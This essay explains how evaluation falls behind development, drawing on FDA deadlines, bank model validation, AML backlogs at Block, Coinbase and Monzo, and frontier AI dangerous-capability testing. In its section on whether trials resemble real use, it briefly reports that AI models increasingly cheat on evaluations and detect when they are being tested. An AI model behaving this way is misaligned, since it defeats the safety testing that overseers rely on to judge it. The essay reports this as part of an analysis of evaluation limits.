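# When Development Outpaces Safety Evaluation: What Organizations Do in the Gap

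## Why evaluation can take longer than development

In many industries, a company has to show that a product is safe before people use it, or at least before many people do. Assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that a product is safe enough for its intended use. It includes running tests and the slower work of reading the results, debating them and making a decision. The assurance cycle is the time from the start of an evaluation to a decision based on its result. If a trial ends in March and leads to an approval in December, the cycle ends in December.

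An organization's release cadence is how often it puts out new versions, from once in several years for some medical products to several times a day for some websites. Nothing ensures that this cadence matches the assurance cycle. Better tools or more engineers can double the pace of development without shortening the time before patients fall ill or adding trained reviewers. When new versions arrive faster than evaluators finish evaluating them, the organization has an assurance gap. This gap can open without negligence, simply because development sped up.

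### Four settings

In the United States, a company tests a new medicine on people and then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve it for sale. The agency takes up to 60 days to judge whether an application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide within ten months, or within six if the drug has priority, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025. Of the roughly 3,700 submissions that count toward the agency's review goals for fiscal year 2024, only 73 were original applications for new active ingredients or biological products. About 3,200 concerned manufacturing changes to approved products.

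Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and they validate these models by checking that they perform as expected and finding where they stop being reliable. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving. Banks also check their customers' activity. Software or staff flag anything unusual, investigators look into each alert, and the bank reports what it judges suspicious to the government. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, gives banks 30 days to file such a report, or 60 if they cannot identify a suspect. Transactions awaiting evaluation pile up in the same way as new versions of a product.

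Software companies typically check a change by running automated tests and having a colleague read the code, and they watch for errors once users have it. Many teams release daily or more often. They can repeat their tests with little effort and can often withdraw a bad version within minutes, whereas a drug maker cannot withdraw a dose that a patient has already taken.

Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, run dangerous-capability evaluations before a release. These test whether a model could carry out, or seriously help someone carry out, catastrophic acts such as biological or cyber attacks. The labs also invite outside groups to test their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that these groups can usually send the model prompts and read its answers,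 but cannot examine its internal workings and receive little technical information about it.

### Waiting for effects, and building the test

Some harms take time to appear, and adding staff does not make them appear sooner. In the 1990s, regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term treatment of a condition that is not life-threatening. The FDA's guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) puts the total at about 1,500, including 300 to 600 people who take the drug for six months and 100 who take it for a year. Most side effects first appear within a few months, but some serious ones may appear only after more than six. The guideline includes the one-year group to detect these. A company that enrolled ten thousand patients at once would still have to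 wait a year to learn the effects of a year of treatment. If evidence from animal studies or related drugs suggests late harm, regulators want a larger or longer study.

Banks face a milder version of this problem. Part of validating a model is comparing its outputs with what later happened, which the Federal Reserve calls outcomes analysis. If a model predicts whether borrowers will default within two years, the bank cannot fully check its predictions on new loans until two years have passed. The bank can shorten the wait by testing the model on old loans, provided the old borrowers resemble the new ones.

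An AI model may answer in seconds or work on a task for hours, but much of the evaluation time goes into making the test. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less (some now get only days) usually have to give up designing new methods, adapting existing ones, building the software through which a model uses tools, and re-running tests that failed. They are left with basic prompting and public benchmarks, which often reveal only the obvious problems.

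Evaluators also have to keep building harder benchmarks, because once every new model scores near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a cybersecurity example in which a client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a "hard mode" of a popular benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, the company's chief executive, said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Drug reviewers have no real counterpart to this problem, because a stronger drug does not make existing blood tests useless.

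### Rare failures and the rule of three

The number of trials is a separate constraint, and simple arithmetic governs it. Suppose that a product fails in a fraction p of its uses, and that one use does not affect another. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has just seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a clean record becomes surprising. Take "surprising" to mean a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

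p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. One failure in those 30,000 raises the upper bound to about 1 in 6,300, and the tester then needs about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. The number of trials needed is the same whether the product took a month or ten years to build.

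Drug regulators reason in the same way. Under the FDA guideline, if 100 patients take a drug for a year and none has a serious adverse event, there is "reasonable assurance" that the true one-year rate is no greater than 3% (3/100). The 1,500 people in a typical program lower that bound to 1 in 500, but only for harms that appear quickly, because most participants do not take the drug for long. Trials are not expected to characterize events that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If a side effect has a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one case among 1,500 patients is about 14%.

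A risk can therefore exist even when no events have been observed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug-safety methods, makes this point when it introduces the rule. It also applies the rule to subgroups, where the rule provides much less reassurance. If 150 of the 1,500 patients are over 75, seeing no events among them rules out only rates above 2%.

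Showing that a self-driving car is safe takes far more trials than showing that a drug is. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked whether test driving could demonstrate that autonomous vehicles are safe. Very roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a fleet would have to cover some 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. The test fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

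The rule is much less of an obstacle where trials are quick and easy to run. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) models each test of a program as a ball drawn from an urn that holds all the inputs the program will meet. Under this model, about 4.61 million tests without a failure support a claim, with 99% confidence, of no more than one failure in a million. The stricter confidence level replaces the 3 in the rule with 4.61. The paper conjectures that many embedded programs, which run inside a device, are small enough for millions of tests to be easy. Buying more computers can speed up a slow evaluation of such programs, but it doesn't help when each trial requires another patient.

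The trials also need to resemble real use, and the tester needs to be able to notice a failure. AI evaluations are weak on both points. Charnock and colleagues point out that prompting alone cannot efficiently cover the enormous range of possible inputs. Results also depend on how the tester tries to elicit a capability, so a harmless answer may only mean that the prompt was poor. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the AI evaluation group METR, told Axios that models are also starting to cheat more on evaluations and to learn when they are being evaluated, so testers can't be sure how the same model would behave elsewhere. Thirty thousand harmless answers from such a model would not establish that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

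### A product that changes during the test

The arithmetic above assumes that all n trials test the same product. In a message to an engineering mailing list, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Lorenzo Strigini points out that the inference from accident-free miles assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". Taken strictly, this means that a software update at mile 200 million resets the count to zero. Few engineers would discard the old miles, but someone then has to show, with additional evidence, that those miles still count for the new software.

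Drug developers largely avoid the difficulty by keeping the product the same. The molecule tested in late trials is generally the one that pharmacies will sell, and when a company later changes how it makes an approved drug, it reports the change to the FDA in a separate submission. Banks have more freedom because the Federal Reserve expects the timing and frequency of validation to depend on how often and how much a model changes.

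For AI models, the problem arises earlier, while the lab is still finishing the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues favor longer periods because they allow deeper testing, but acknowledge that a model may change considerably in the 20 business days before release, so the version tested may differ too much from the one released. Extra time therefore lets testers evaluate a version more thoroughly, but the public won't use that version unless the lab stops changing the model.

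### Scarce reviewers

People who can judge the evidence are hard to find, partly because the job requires more than expertise. The Federal Reserve wants bank models to face "effective challenge" from people who know the subject, are independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organization to get something changed. The people who know a model best are usually those who built it, and they are unlikely to be independent enough to review it. A bank that doubles its modeling team gains no additional reviewers, and may have hired people who could otherwise have done the reviewing.

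Shortages at both the labs and the outside testers can slow AI evaluation. Labs need staff to supervise the testers and set up safeguards against leaks, and Charnock and colleagues note that the people with the right experience may have no time for it. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with other groups and quickly hit its usage cap. A group that has hit the cap can't send more prompts by hiring more staff. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, Jake Taylor attributes the failure to evaluators not working inside and alongside the frontier labs, which the small team Taylor helped assemble had neither the funding nor the access to do.

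### Latency and throughput

Evaluation can be too slow in latency, which is how long one evaluation takes, or in throughput, which is how many evaluations an organization completes per month. The two problems call for different remedies, and an organization can do badly on one and well on the other. The FDA's standard review of a drug with a new active ingredient takes about a year, including the 60-day filing period, yet the agency gets through roughly 300 submissions of all kinds each month.

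Suppose an evaluation takes 8 weeks and a company ships a new version every 5 weeks. If evaluators start on version 1 the day it ships, they finish in week 8, three weeks after version 2 has replaced it. A single team that evaluates the versions in order falls further behind with each one. A second team would keep the delay from growing, but each result would still arrive three weeks after the company had replaced the version it describes.

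| Version | Ships in week | Replaced in week | Result with one team | Result with two teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | week 8 | week 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | week 16 | week 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 15 | week 24 | week 18 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 | week 32 | week 23 |

With one team, the fourth result comes twelve weeks after the company replaced the version tested. With two teams, the company strictly speaking no longer has an assurance gap, because it gets a result for every version and evaluations finish as often as versions arrive. But each result still comes three weeks too late to affect the version it describes. Hiring a third team would not help, because adding teams raises throughput without reducing the latency of each evaluation.

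More people can reduce latency only if the work can be divided. Tests of biological and cyber capabilities can run at the same time, but a year of exposure to a drug can't be split among teams. If the 8 weeks consist of 2 weeks to build the test, 4 to run it and 2 to interpret the results, and only the running can be split, two teams working on the same version would finish in 6 weeks, a week after the next version ships. Four teams would finish in 5 weeks, just as it ships. No number of teams could finish in less than 4 weeks, because building the test and interpreting the results would still take that long.

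The company could also hold each version at a release gate, a decision point that a product may not pass until the required evidence is available. With two teams working separately, it could still release every 5 weeks, but each version would reach users 8 weeks after the developers finished it. With one team, it could release only every 8 weeks. Under a gate, high latency therefore delays every release by a fixed amount, while low throughput makes releases less frequent.

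### How a queue grows

Low throughput has a further cost, because evaluations that nobody has begun accumulate. Let a be the number of products, versions or cases that arrive per month and c the number that the evaluators complete. If a is larger than c, and the queue starts empty, the backlog after t months is

(a − c)t.

If a bank's systems raise 1,200 alerts a month and its investigators can close only 1,000, the backlog is 200 alerts after one month and 2,400 after a year. A new alert then waits about 2.4 months while investigators clear the ones ahead of it. People outside the department wait that much longer for a result, even though each investigation takes no more work than before.

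If the bank hires enough investigators to close 1,200 alerts a month, the backlog stops growing but stays at 2,400. To clear it within another year, the bank has to close 1,400 a month, well above what it will need afterwards, and it has to find and train the extra investigators while the queue is still growing. The formula gives only the trend, and real arrivals are uneven, so queues form in bad months even where a and c are equal on average.

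A deadline may not reveal such a queue. According to the FFIEC manual, the 30 days a US bank has to report suspicious activity start only after an appropriate review has found the activity suspicious, not when software flags a transaction. A bank could therefore file every report on time while unopened alerts pile up. The manual's guidance on preventing this is less precise. Review should happen within a "reasonable period of time", and staffing should take account of transaction volume.

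An organization whose evaluations cannot keep up has these options, alone or in combination:

- test faster
- test less
- test later, when people are already using the product
- test only some versions
- expose fewer people until the results are in
- develop more slowly

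## Reviews that must finish by a deadline

The easiest way to speed up evaluations is to set a deadline for each one. In the resulting compressed review, evaluators apply the same formal checks and official standard of evidence as before, but they have less time for follow-up questions, outside advice and disagreement.

The best-documented case comes from American drug regulation. In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a bargain between the agency, Congress and interest groups, drug companies would pay fees that the FDA could spend on staff, and the FDA would finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for priority drugs, which improve markedly on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. A 1997 law shortened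 the standard deadline to ten months.

Missing the target could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars. In 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on new-drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Congress has kept renewing the law, and before each renewal the FDA writes a letter stating what it will do in return for the fees, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

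Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts (PDUFA)*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. But the law introduced new money and new deadlines together, so the fall does not show how much the deadlines alone sped up approvals.

### Approvals bunch before the deadline

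*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines how review deadlines affected individual decisions, using 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, it estimates an approval hazard, the chance that the agency approves a drug in that month if it has not already done so. The model adjusts for the year of submission, the size of the FDA's drug staff and differences among the 50 largest companies.

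For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, the hazard in month 6 was about 17.5 times what it was in that month before the law. The same ratio was only 2.1 for month 4 and 1.5 for month 8. The law therefore raised the hazard about eight times as much in month 6 as in month 4. Carpenter and colleagues describe this difference as an eightfold increase in the hazard between the two months, which their table does not quite support. Its figures for the years before the law are the reciprocals of its figures for the years after (0.057 and 17.5 in month 6), so each pair is a single comparison between the two periods. The ratios were also high in months 7 and 9, at 11.1 and 9.7, which suggests that many reviews ran slightly past the deadline.

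Standard drugs provide a better test because their deadline moved. These are the hazard ratios under the two deadlines, relative to the model's baseline:

| Month of review | Twelve-month deadline | Ten-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

When the deadline moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved to month 10 too. This second peak is less distinct, and month 10 is not statistically different from months 11 and 12. Still, it is hard to see what about the drugs themselves would have shifted the peak by two months in the same year the deadline changed.

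### Later safety problems

Bunching would be harmless if the reviewers had finished their work by then. To check this, Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs approved under the deadlines and compared those approved in the deadline month or the month before with the rest. They adjusted for the disease, the number of earlier drugs for it, priority status, the company's experience and the year.

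Drugs approved just before a deadline had an odds ratio of 3.27 for a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 for withdrawal from the market for safety reasons. Safety alerts were also more common. Companies discontinued particular forms of these drugs somewhat more often, but chance could explain that difference.

An odds ratio compares odds, though the paper words it as a ratio of probabilities. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). Suppose 5% of ordinary drugs later receive a black-box warning. Their odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 3.27 gives odds of 0.172, or a probability of about 15%, which is 2.9 times as high. If 40% of ordinary drugs received a warning, the same odds ratio would give a probability of 69%, only 1.7 times as high. Since withdrawals and new black-box warnings are fairly rare,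 the paper's wording overstates the difference in risk only a little.

The small number of events matters more, because the paper's standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. The data therefore suggest an excess of safety problems, but its size is very uncertain.

### The dispute over the 2008 figures

Carpenter had published a similar finding in March 2008, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem (a black-box warning or a withdrawal), compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA replied it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, called the difference between the two datasets "considerable" and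 said the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

That July, Carpenter published a correction, the raw data and a 151-page memo. He admitted to omitting "four or five of the black box warnings" but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had a severe problem, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio between the groups to three, from nearly five.

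Those percentages are about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 had belonged in the comparison group, the contrast would have shrunk to 11% against 7%. So the result depends heavily on which drugs count as near-deadline. The two sides did not agree on that, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority.

Drugs that the FDA first turned down may explain part of the disagreement. Sacks and Shamsuddin (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, examined 302 applications for new drugs and found that the FDA approved half the first time. Another 71 were approved after the company resubmitted, with a median delay of 435 days. The 2012 paper measured time from the first submission, so a drug approved on the second attempt would usually fall in its comparison group, even if reviewers had rushed to finish the second review.

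### Whether the deadline caused the harm

Even with perfect records, drugs approved near a deadline might look worse than the rest for reasons other than haste. Reviewers presumably finish the straightforward applications early, which leaves a larger share of difficult drugs for the final weeks. The comparison group also includes drugs that the agency had sent back, which gave companies more than a year to answer objections. Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with others matched on observable traits, but they concede that no such method can rule out a difference that nobody recorded.

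There is some evidence on how a deadline could do damage. Reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of the process, which is also when the FDA consults its advisory committees of outside experts. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of rushing to finalize labels. Among drugs approved between 1986 and 2006, those reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go before an advisory committee. Drugs approved just before a deadline seemed less likely still, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. If labels suffer most, we would expect missing warnings on drugs that deserved approval anyway. That would explain the excess of later black-box warnings better than the excess of withdrawals.

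FDA researchers have continued to dispute the link. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalyzed the 2012 results in *Time Enough for Safety*, using what they considered a clean dataset and adding confounding variables they thought were missing. They found the relationship neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues studied 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onward. Thirty later received black-box warnings and 11 left the market for safety reasons. The timing of approval within the review period predicted neither outcome. They concluded that reviewers probably could not have foreseen these problems from the data they had.

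A study by outside researchers in the same year reached a different conclusion. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 through 2010 and found that near-deadline approvals had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Downing's team had more events with which to detect a modest effect. They included biological products and counted the FDA's safety communications, which made up 59 of their 123 events.

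Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so speed alone is evidently not dangerous. Most likely, drugs with few problems are reviewed faster, which probably also explains some of the excess in safety events among drugs approved near the deadline.

Calendar dates avoid this difficulty, because the time of year does not affect how hard a drug is to evaluate. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of American approvals since 1980 came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In a sample from Europe and Asia, the figure was 21%. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea but not in the West.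 None of these dates is a formal deadline, but the researchers suggest that regulators want to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects, after adjusting for disease and year. They were no more chemically novel than other drugs. Drugs whose submission dates made them due in December showed no such excess, which is evidence against the idea that companies time their weakest applications for a busy month. The American estimate is only marginally significant with full controls, but the European evidence is stronger. Reports of adverse effects are also a crude measure because widely used drugs generate more of them, although the American result held after controlling for market size.

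The studies provide strong evidence that deadlines change when regulators decide. The evidence that rushed decisions are worse is weaker but still reasonable, since it covers both formal and informal deadlines. The true effect is probably smaller than the 2012 odds ratios suggest.

### Earlier access against later harm

A shortened review can cause some harm and still be worthwhile, because patients also suffer while they wait for a useful drug. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm at no more than 56,000 life-years, pessimistically assuming that the law caused every safety withdrawal since it passed and that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody.

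That is a good argument for the law as a whole but a weaker one for the deadlines, because some of the benefit came from the reviewers the fees paid for. The 56,000 figure also covers only drugs that left the market, so it omits the main harm of haste if that harm is a missing warning on a drug that stays in use.

Cohen and colleagues estimate that December approvals cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. This rough figure assumes that the drugs caused all the reported deaths. They could not measure the benefits to patients. They point out that if regulators are generally too cautious, relaxing the standard might save lives, but then regulators should relax it all year, not only for drugs that come up for decision just before a holiday.

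Proposed remedies try to keep reviews fast while reducing the rush before deadlines. Cohen and colleagues suggest capping each month's approvals at twice the monthly average of the previous eleven months, or holding drugs approved in a rush for a second review in January. In an interview reported by KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, Carpenter said that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a large increase in full-time staff. The deadlines remain, and *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity* reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 positions in April 2025.

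### Visible delays and late errors

Suppose a reviewer has a week left and one unanswered question about a drug's effect on the liver. If the reviewer misses the deadline, managers know the next morning, and the miss counts against a target that the agency's funding depends on. If the reviewer approves the drug and the liver problem is real, it may take years to emerge. HealthDay reports that the median time from approval to the first safety event in the Downing study was 4.2 years. Even then, nobody could trace the harm to the lack of an extra week of review. Carpenter said of the 2008 findings that "you can't point to any single case" in which two more months would have helped.

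Better monitoring does not necessarily reveal errors sooner. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to demand safety studies after approval, but a review of 560 drugs found no change in the overall time to a drug's first safety action, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*. Regulators also get no visible credit for caution because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody observes the injuries that a rejected drug would have caused.

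In any field, not just medicine, where managers can count late decisions within a week but learn about wrong ones years later, conscientious people will tend to resolve doubts in favor of finishing on time. Managers can weaken that pressure by letting reviewers miss a deadline for a stated reason, as the FDA began to do in 2008. They can also track how close to the deadline each decision is made. A cluster in the last few weeks does not prove that the decisions are bad, since people also finish good work at the last minute, but managers can spot it within months and use it to choose which decisions to recheck.

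## Backlogs when a business grows faster than its checks

A reviewer with a deadline has to decide on time, and the quality of the decision may suffer. A company whose checks run alongside a live product can instead use a deferred review, in which the product stays in use while required checks queue. The company still intends to do every check in full, so its official standards have not changed.

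The most detailed accounts come from financial technology, where regulators publish their findings when they penalize a firm. Block, Coinbase and Monzo all paid penalties because their checks did not keep up with their rapid growth.

### Customer checks, alerts and reports

Financial companies have to watch for money laundering, which means disguising money that comes from crime. When a customer opens an account, the company confirms who they are, finds out what the account is for and where the money comes from, and uses this information to rate the customer's risk. For high-risk customers, staff carry out enhanced due diligence, which involves asking for more information, searching public databases and updating the file more often.

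A customer's risk rating can also affect how readily the monitoring software flags their transactions. According to *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc* (2023), an order by the New York State Department of Financial Services, a low-risk customer may be able to move a sum that would trigger an alert for a high-risk one. As at a bank, analysts look into each alert, and the company files a suspicious activity report if they still have doubts.

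New York's rules call for monitoring transactions after they have gone through, so reviewing an alert can stop the customer's next payments but not the one that triggered it. A day's delay may do little harm, but a criminal can keep using the account throughout a four-month delay.

### Block's growing queue

Block runs Cash App, a phone app for sending money. NYDFS's *In the Matter of Block, Inc*, the April 2025 order that settled the state's case, reports that Block's backlog of transaction alerts grew from about 18,000 in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers would generate and how many staff it would need. New monitoring tools also lengthened the queue by flagging more transactions.

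In the backlog formula, (a − c)t, the yearly shortfall is a − c. The queue grew by about 151,000 alerts. If that took two years, new alerts exceeded completed reviews by about 75,500 a year, or 6,300 a month. But the order gives only the years, so the growth could have taken anywhere from about one year to three. The shortfall would then be between 50,000 and 150,000 a year. American Banker's *New York fines Block for Cash App anti-money-laundering lapses* reports that regulators pointed to rapid growth between 2019 and 2020, so the shortfall was probably largest towards the end of the period.

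The order does not give the number of alerts that arrived each year, so the shortfall of 75,500 does not show how understaffed Block was. If 100,000 alerts arrived, analysts reviewed only about a quarter of them. If a million arrived, analysts reviewed about 92%, and a fairly small increase in staff would have stopped the queue from growing.

Under Block's procedures, analysts had 60 days from an alert to recommend whether to file a report. Between February 2021 and September 2022, an average of 70 days passed before a case investigation began. Reports reached the government an average of 129 days after the alert, and some took more than a year. The 129-day average excludes alerts that did not lead to a report.

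NYDFS concluded that the delays let potentially illicit activity continue, but did not estimate how much. It also described a network of 25 to 30 people who opened 8,359 accounts using false information. Faster review might have caught them sooner, but this is an inference, since NYDFS presents the case as a failure of the checks at sign-up. Block paid $40 million. Claims Journal's *Jack Dorsey's Block to Pay New York $40 Million* (2025) reports that the company did not admit the findings.

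Slow reviews can also harm customers directly. Cash App automatically locked some accounts after suspicious transactions, and the New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $45 Million from Block* (2026) alleges that users often lost access to their money for weeks. Locking an account protects against crime while a case waits for review, but when reviews are slow, it also keeps innocent people from their wages.

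### Coinbase's contractors

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, grew even more abruptly. In May 2021 it signed up fifteen times as many customers as in January 2020, and by November 2021 it was handling twenty-five times as many transactions a month. By the end of that year it had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old, and 14,000 customers were waiting for enhanced due diligence.

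The company hired more than 1,000 contractors as temporary reviewers to clear the backlog, a practice called surge staffing. It told NYDFS that it could finish by the end of February 2022. In April it reported that the alert backlog was gone.

By then Coinbase had reason to doubt the contractors' work. Its training had not been adequate for so many people, and it had not properly tracked attendance. The firms supplying the contractors did not always check quality to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks. By March, its own reviewers had found serious problems with some contractors. In May it hired an audit firm to examine three of them, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts.

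The auditors reported in July that more than half of the alerts they sampled from the three contractors had failed the quality check. For one contractor, 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one type failed, and for another, 73% of the sampled alerts of one type failed. Coinbase decided to review again the roughly 52,000 alerts those two had cleared. It did not tell the regulator about the problems until July.

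These rates do not apply to all 1,000 contractors, because Coinbase picked the three for audit after finding problems with their work. A failed quality check also may not mean that the analyst missed a criminal, since an analyst can close a harmless alert correctly but document the reasons badly. But the company couldn't rely on any of those decisions without checking them again.

Poor reviews also reduce throughput. If a team closes c alerts a month and a fraction f have to be redone, it completes only c(1 − f) usable reviews. A team that closes 10,000 alerts completes 5,000 usable reviews if half have to be redone, and only 400 if 96% do. The count of open alerts doesn't show this, because it falls by one whether the analyst spent an hour on the case or a minute.

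NYDFS found possible money laundering and drug trafficking among the activity that Coinbase had missed, at least initially, because of the backlog, but had not determined the full extent. A related case in Ireland gives a rough idea of what unreviewed transactions can contain. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) describes software faults at Coinbase Europe that left about 30.4 million transactions without proper monitoring over twelve months. The company took almost three years to check them, and then filed 2,708 reports of suspected crimes, including fraud and child sexual exploitation, or about one report for every 11,000 transactions. No one could know in advance which of the deferred checks mattered, but letting them wait is tempting because nearly all would have found nothing.

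### How Monzo's restriction failed

Monzo is a British app-based bank. It grew from around 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK.

Monzo wanted customers to be able to join easily, and relied on monitoring their transactions afterwards to catch problems. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), which sets out the regulator's case, says this did not work because Monzo had not asked customers what they would use their accounts for, so its staff had little basis for judging which transactions were unusual. In the first half of 2019, reviewers marked 45% of alerts "undecided". An outside reviewer examined 30 cases that Monzo's staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14.

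In August 2020, at the regulator's request, Monzo applied for a formal restriction that barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers while it repaired its controls. The restriction included 19 tests for identifying these customers, partly because Monzo had no clear definition of high risk.

The bank kept opening such accounts for nearly two years. It failed to apply the new controls to applications already in progress. It accepted people whose addresses should have marked them as high-risk and people applying from devices already linked to at least two other customers. It also took on businesses without properly assessing the risks of their industries.

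The FCA said publicly that Monzo signed up over 34,000 high-risk customers. That figure appears to come from Monzo's own estimate that 34,262 such customers may have joined because it skipped controls or applied them to the wrong information. The FCA separately found that Monzo had opened 26,325 accounts for high-risk customers in breach of the restriction, and another 6,714 without taking required steps or documenting its decisions. The estimate and the finding partly overlap, so adding them would count some customers twice.

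A law firm that Monzo hired traced the breaches to weak governance. At times it was unclear who was responsible for parts of the restriction, and some key employees did not know it existed. Staff testing the new controls did not always know the controls had to satisfy the restriction. In February 2021, after reporting a first breach, Monzo told the regulator it had found no systemic problem. More breaches followed, and a full internal review in September found still more.

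The restriction also relied on Monzo to recognize high-risk customers, and poor risk assessment was one of the failings that had led to the restriction. The 19 tests helped, but Monzo still had to build them into its systems quickly, with few specialists available.

### Informal shortcuts

These companies lightened the work without announcing that they were lowering their standards, starting with the checks at sign-up. NYDFS found that Coinbase had treated customer checks as a "check-the-box exercise", and that a retail customer's file had often held little more than a copy of a photo ID. Monzo stopped verifying addresses in early 2019 and accepted customers who claimed to live at Buckingham Palace. Light checks at sign-up save time at first but make later reviews harder, because the analyst knows less about the customer.

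A company can also shorten the queue by making its software less sensitive. Block's system raised no alert on some Bitcoin transfers until more than 1% of the recipient's wallet had links to terrorism, and did not block them automatically until the figure passed 10%. The NYDFS criticized Block for setting these thresholds without a risk analysis, but did not find that the company had chosen them to save work.

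The evidence against U.S. Bank is clearer. Its parent company accepted, in a statement of facts published by the US Department of Justice, that the bank had capped the number of alerts based on its staffing levels. Such a cap leaves no visible backlog because the software never generates the alerts that staff don't have time to review.

Raising a threshold can still be reasonable. Monzo's system produced many false alarms, and an outside review faulted the bank for not adjusting it. But a company that raises a threshold should examine a sample of the transactions below the new one to see what it would miss. Setting a cap by the number of available staff doesn't include this check.

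The companies also kept growing while they repaired their checks. NYDFS sent Coinbase its examination report in September 2020, eight months before sign-ups reached fifteen times their earlier level. While Coinbase re-checked its older customers, it did not restrict all of their accounts. The order against Coinbase describes the growth as unexpected and does not show that managers knowingly chose growth over safety. The New York Attorney General alleges that Block, by contrast, knew fraud was rising sharply and increased its marketing anyway.

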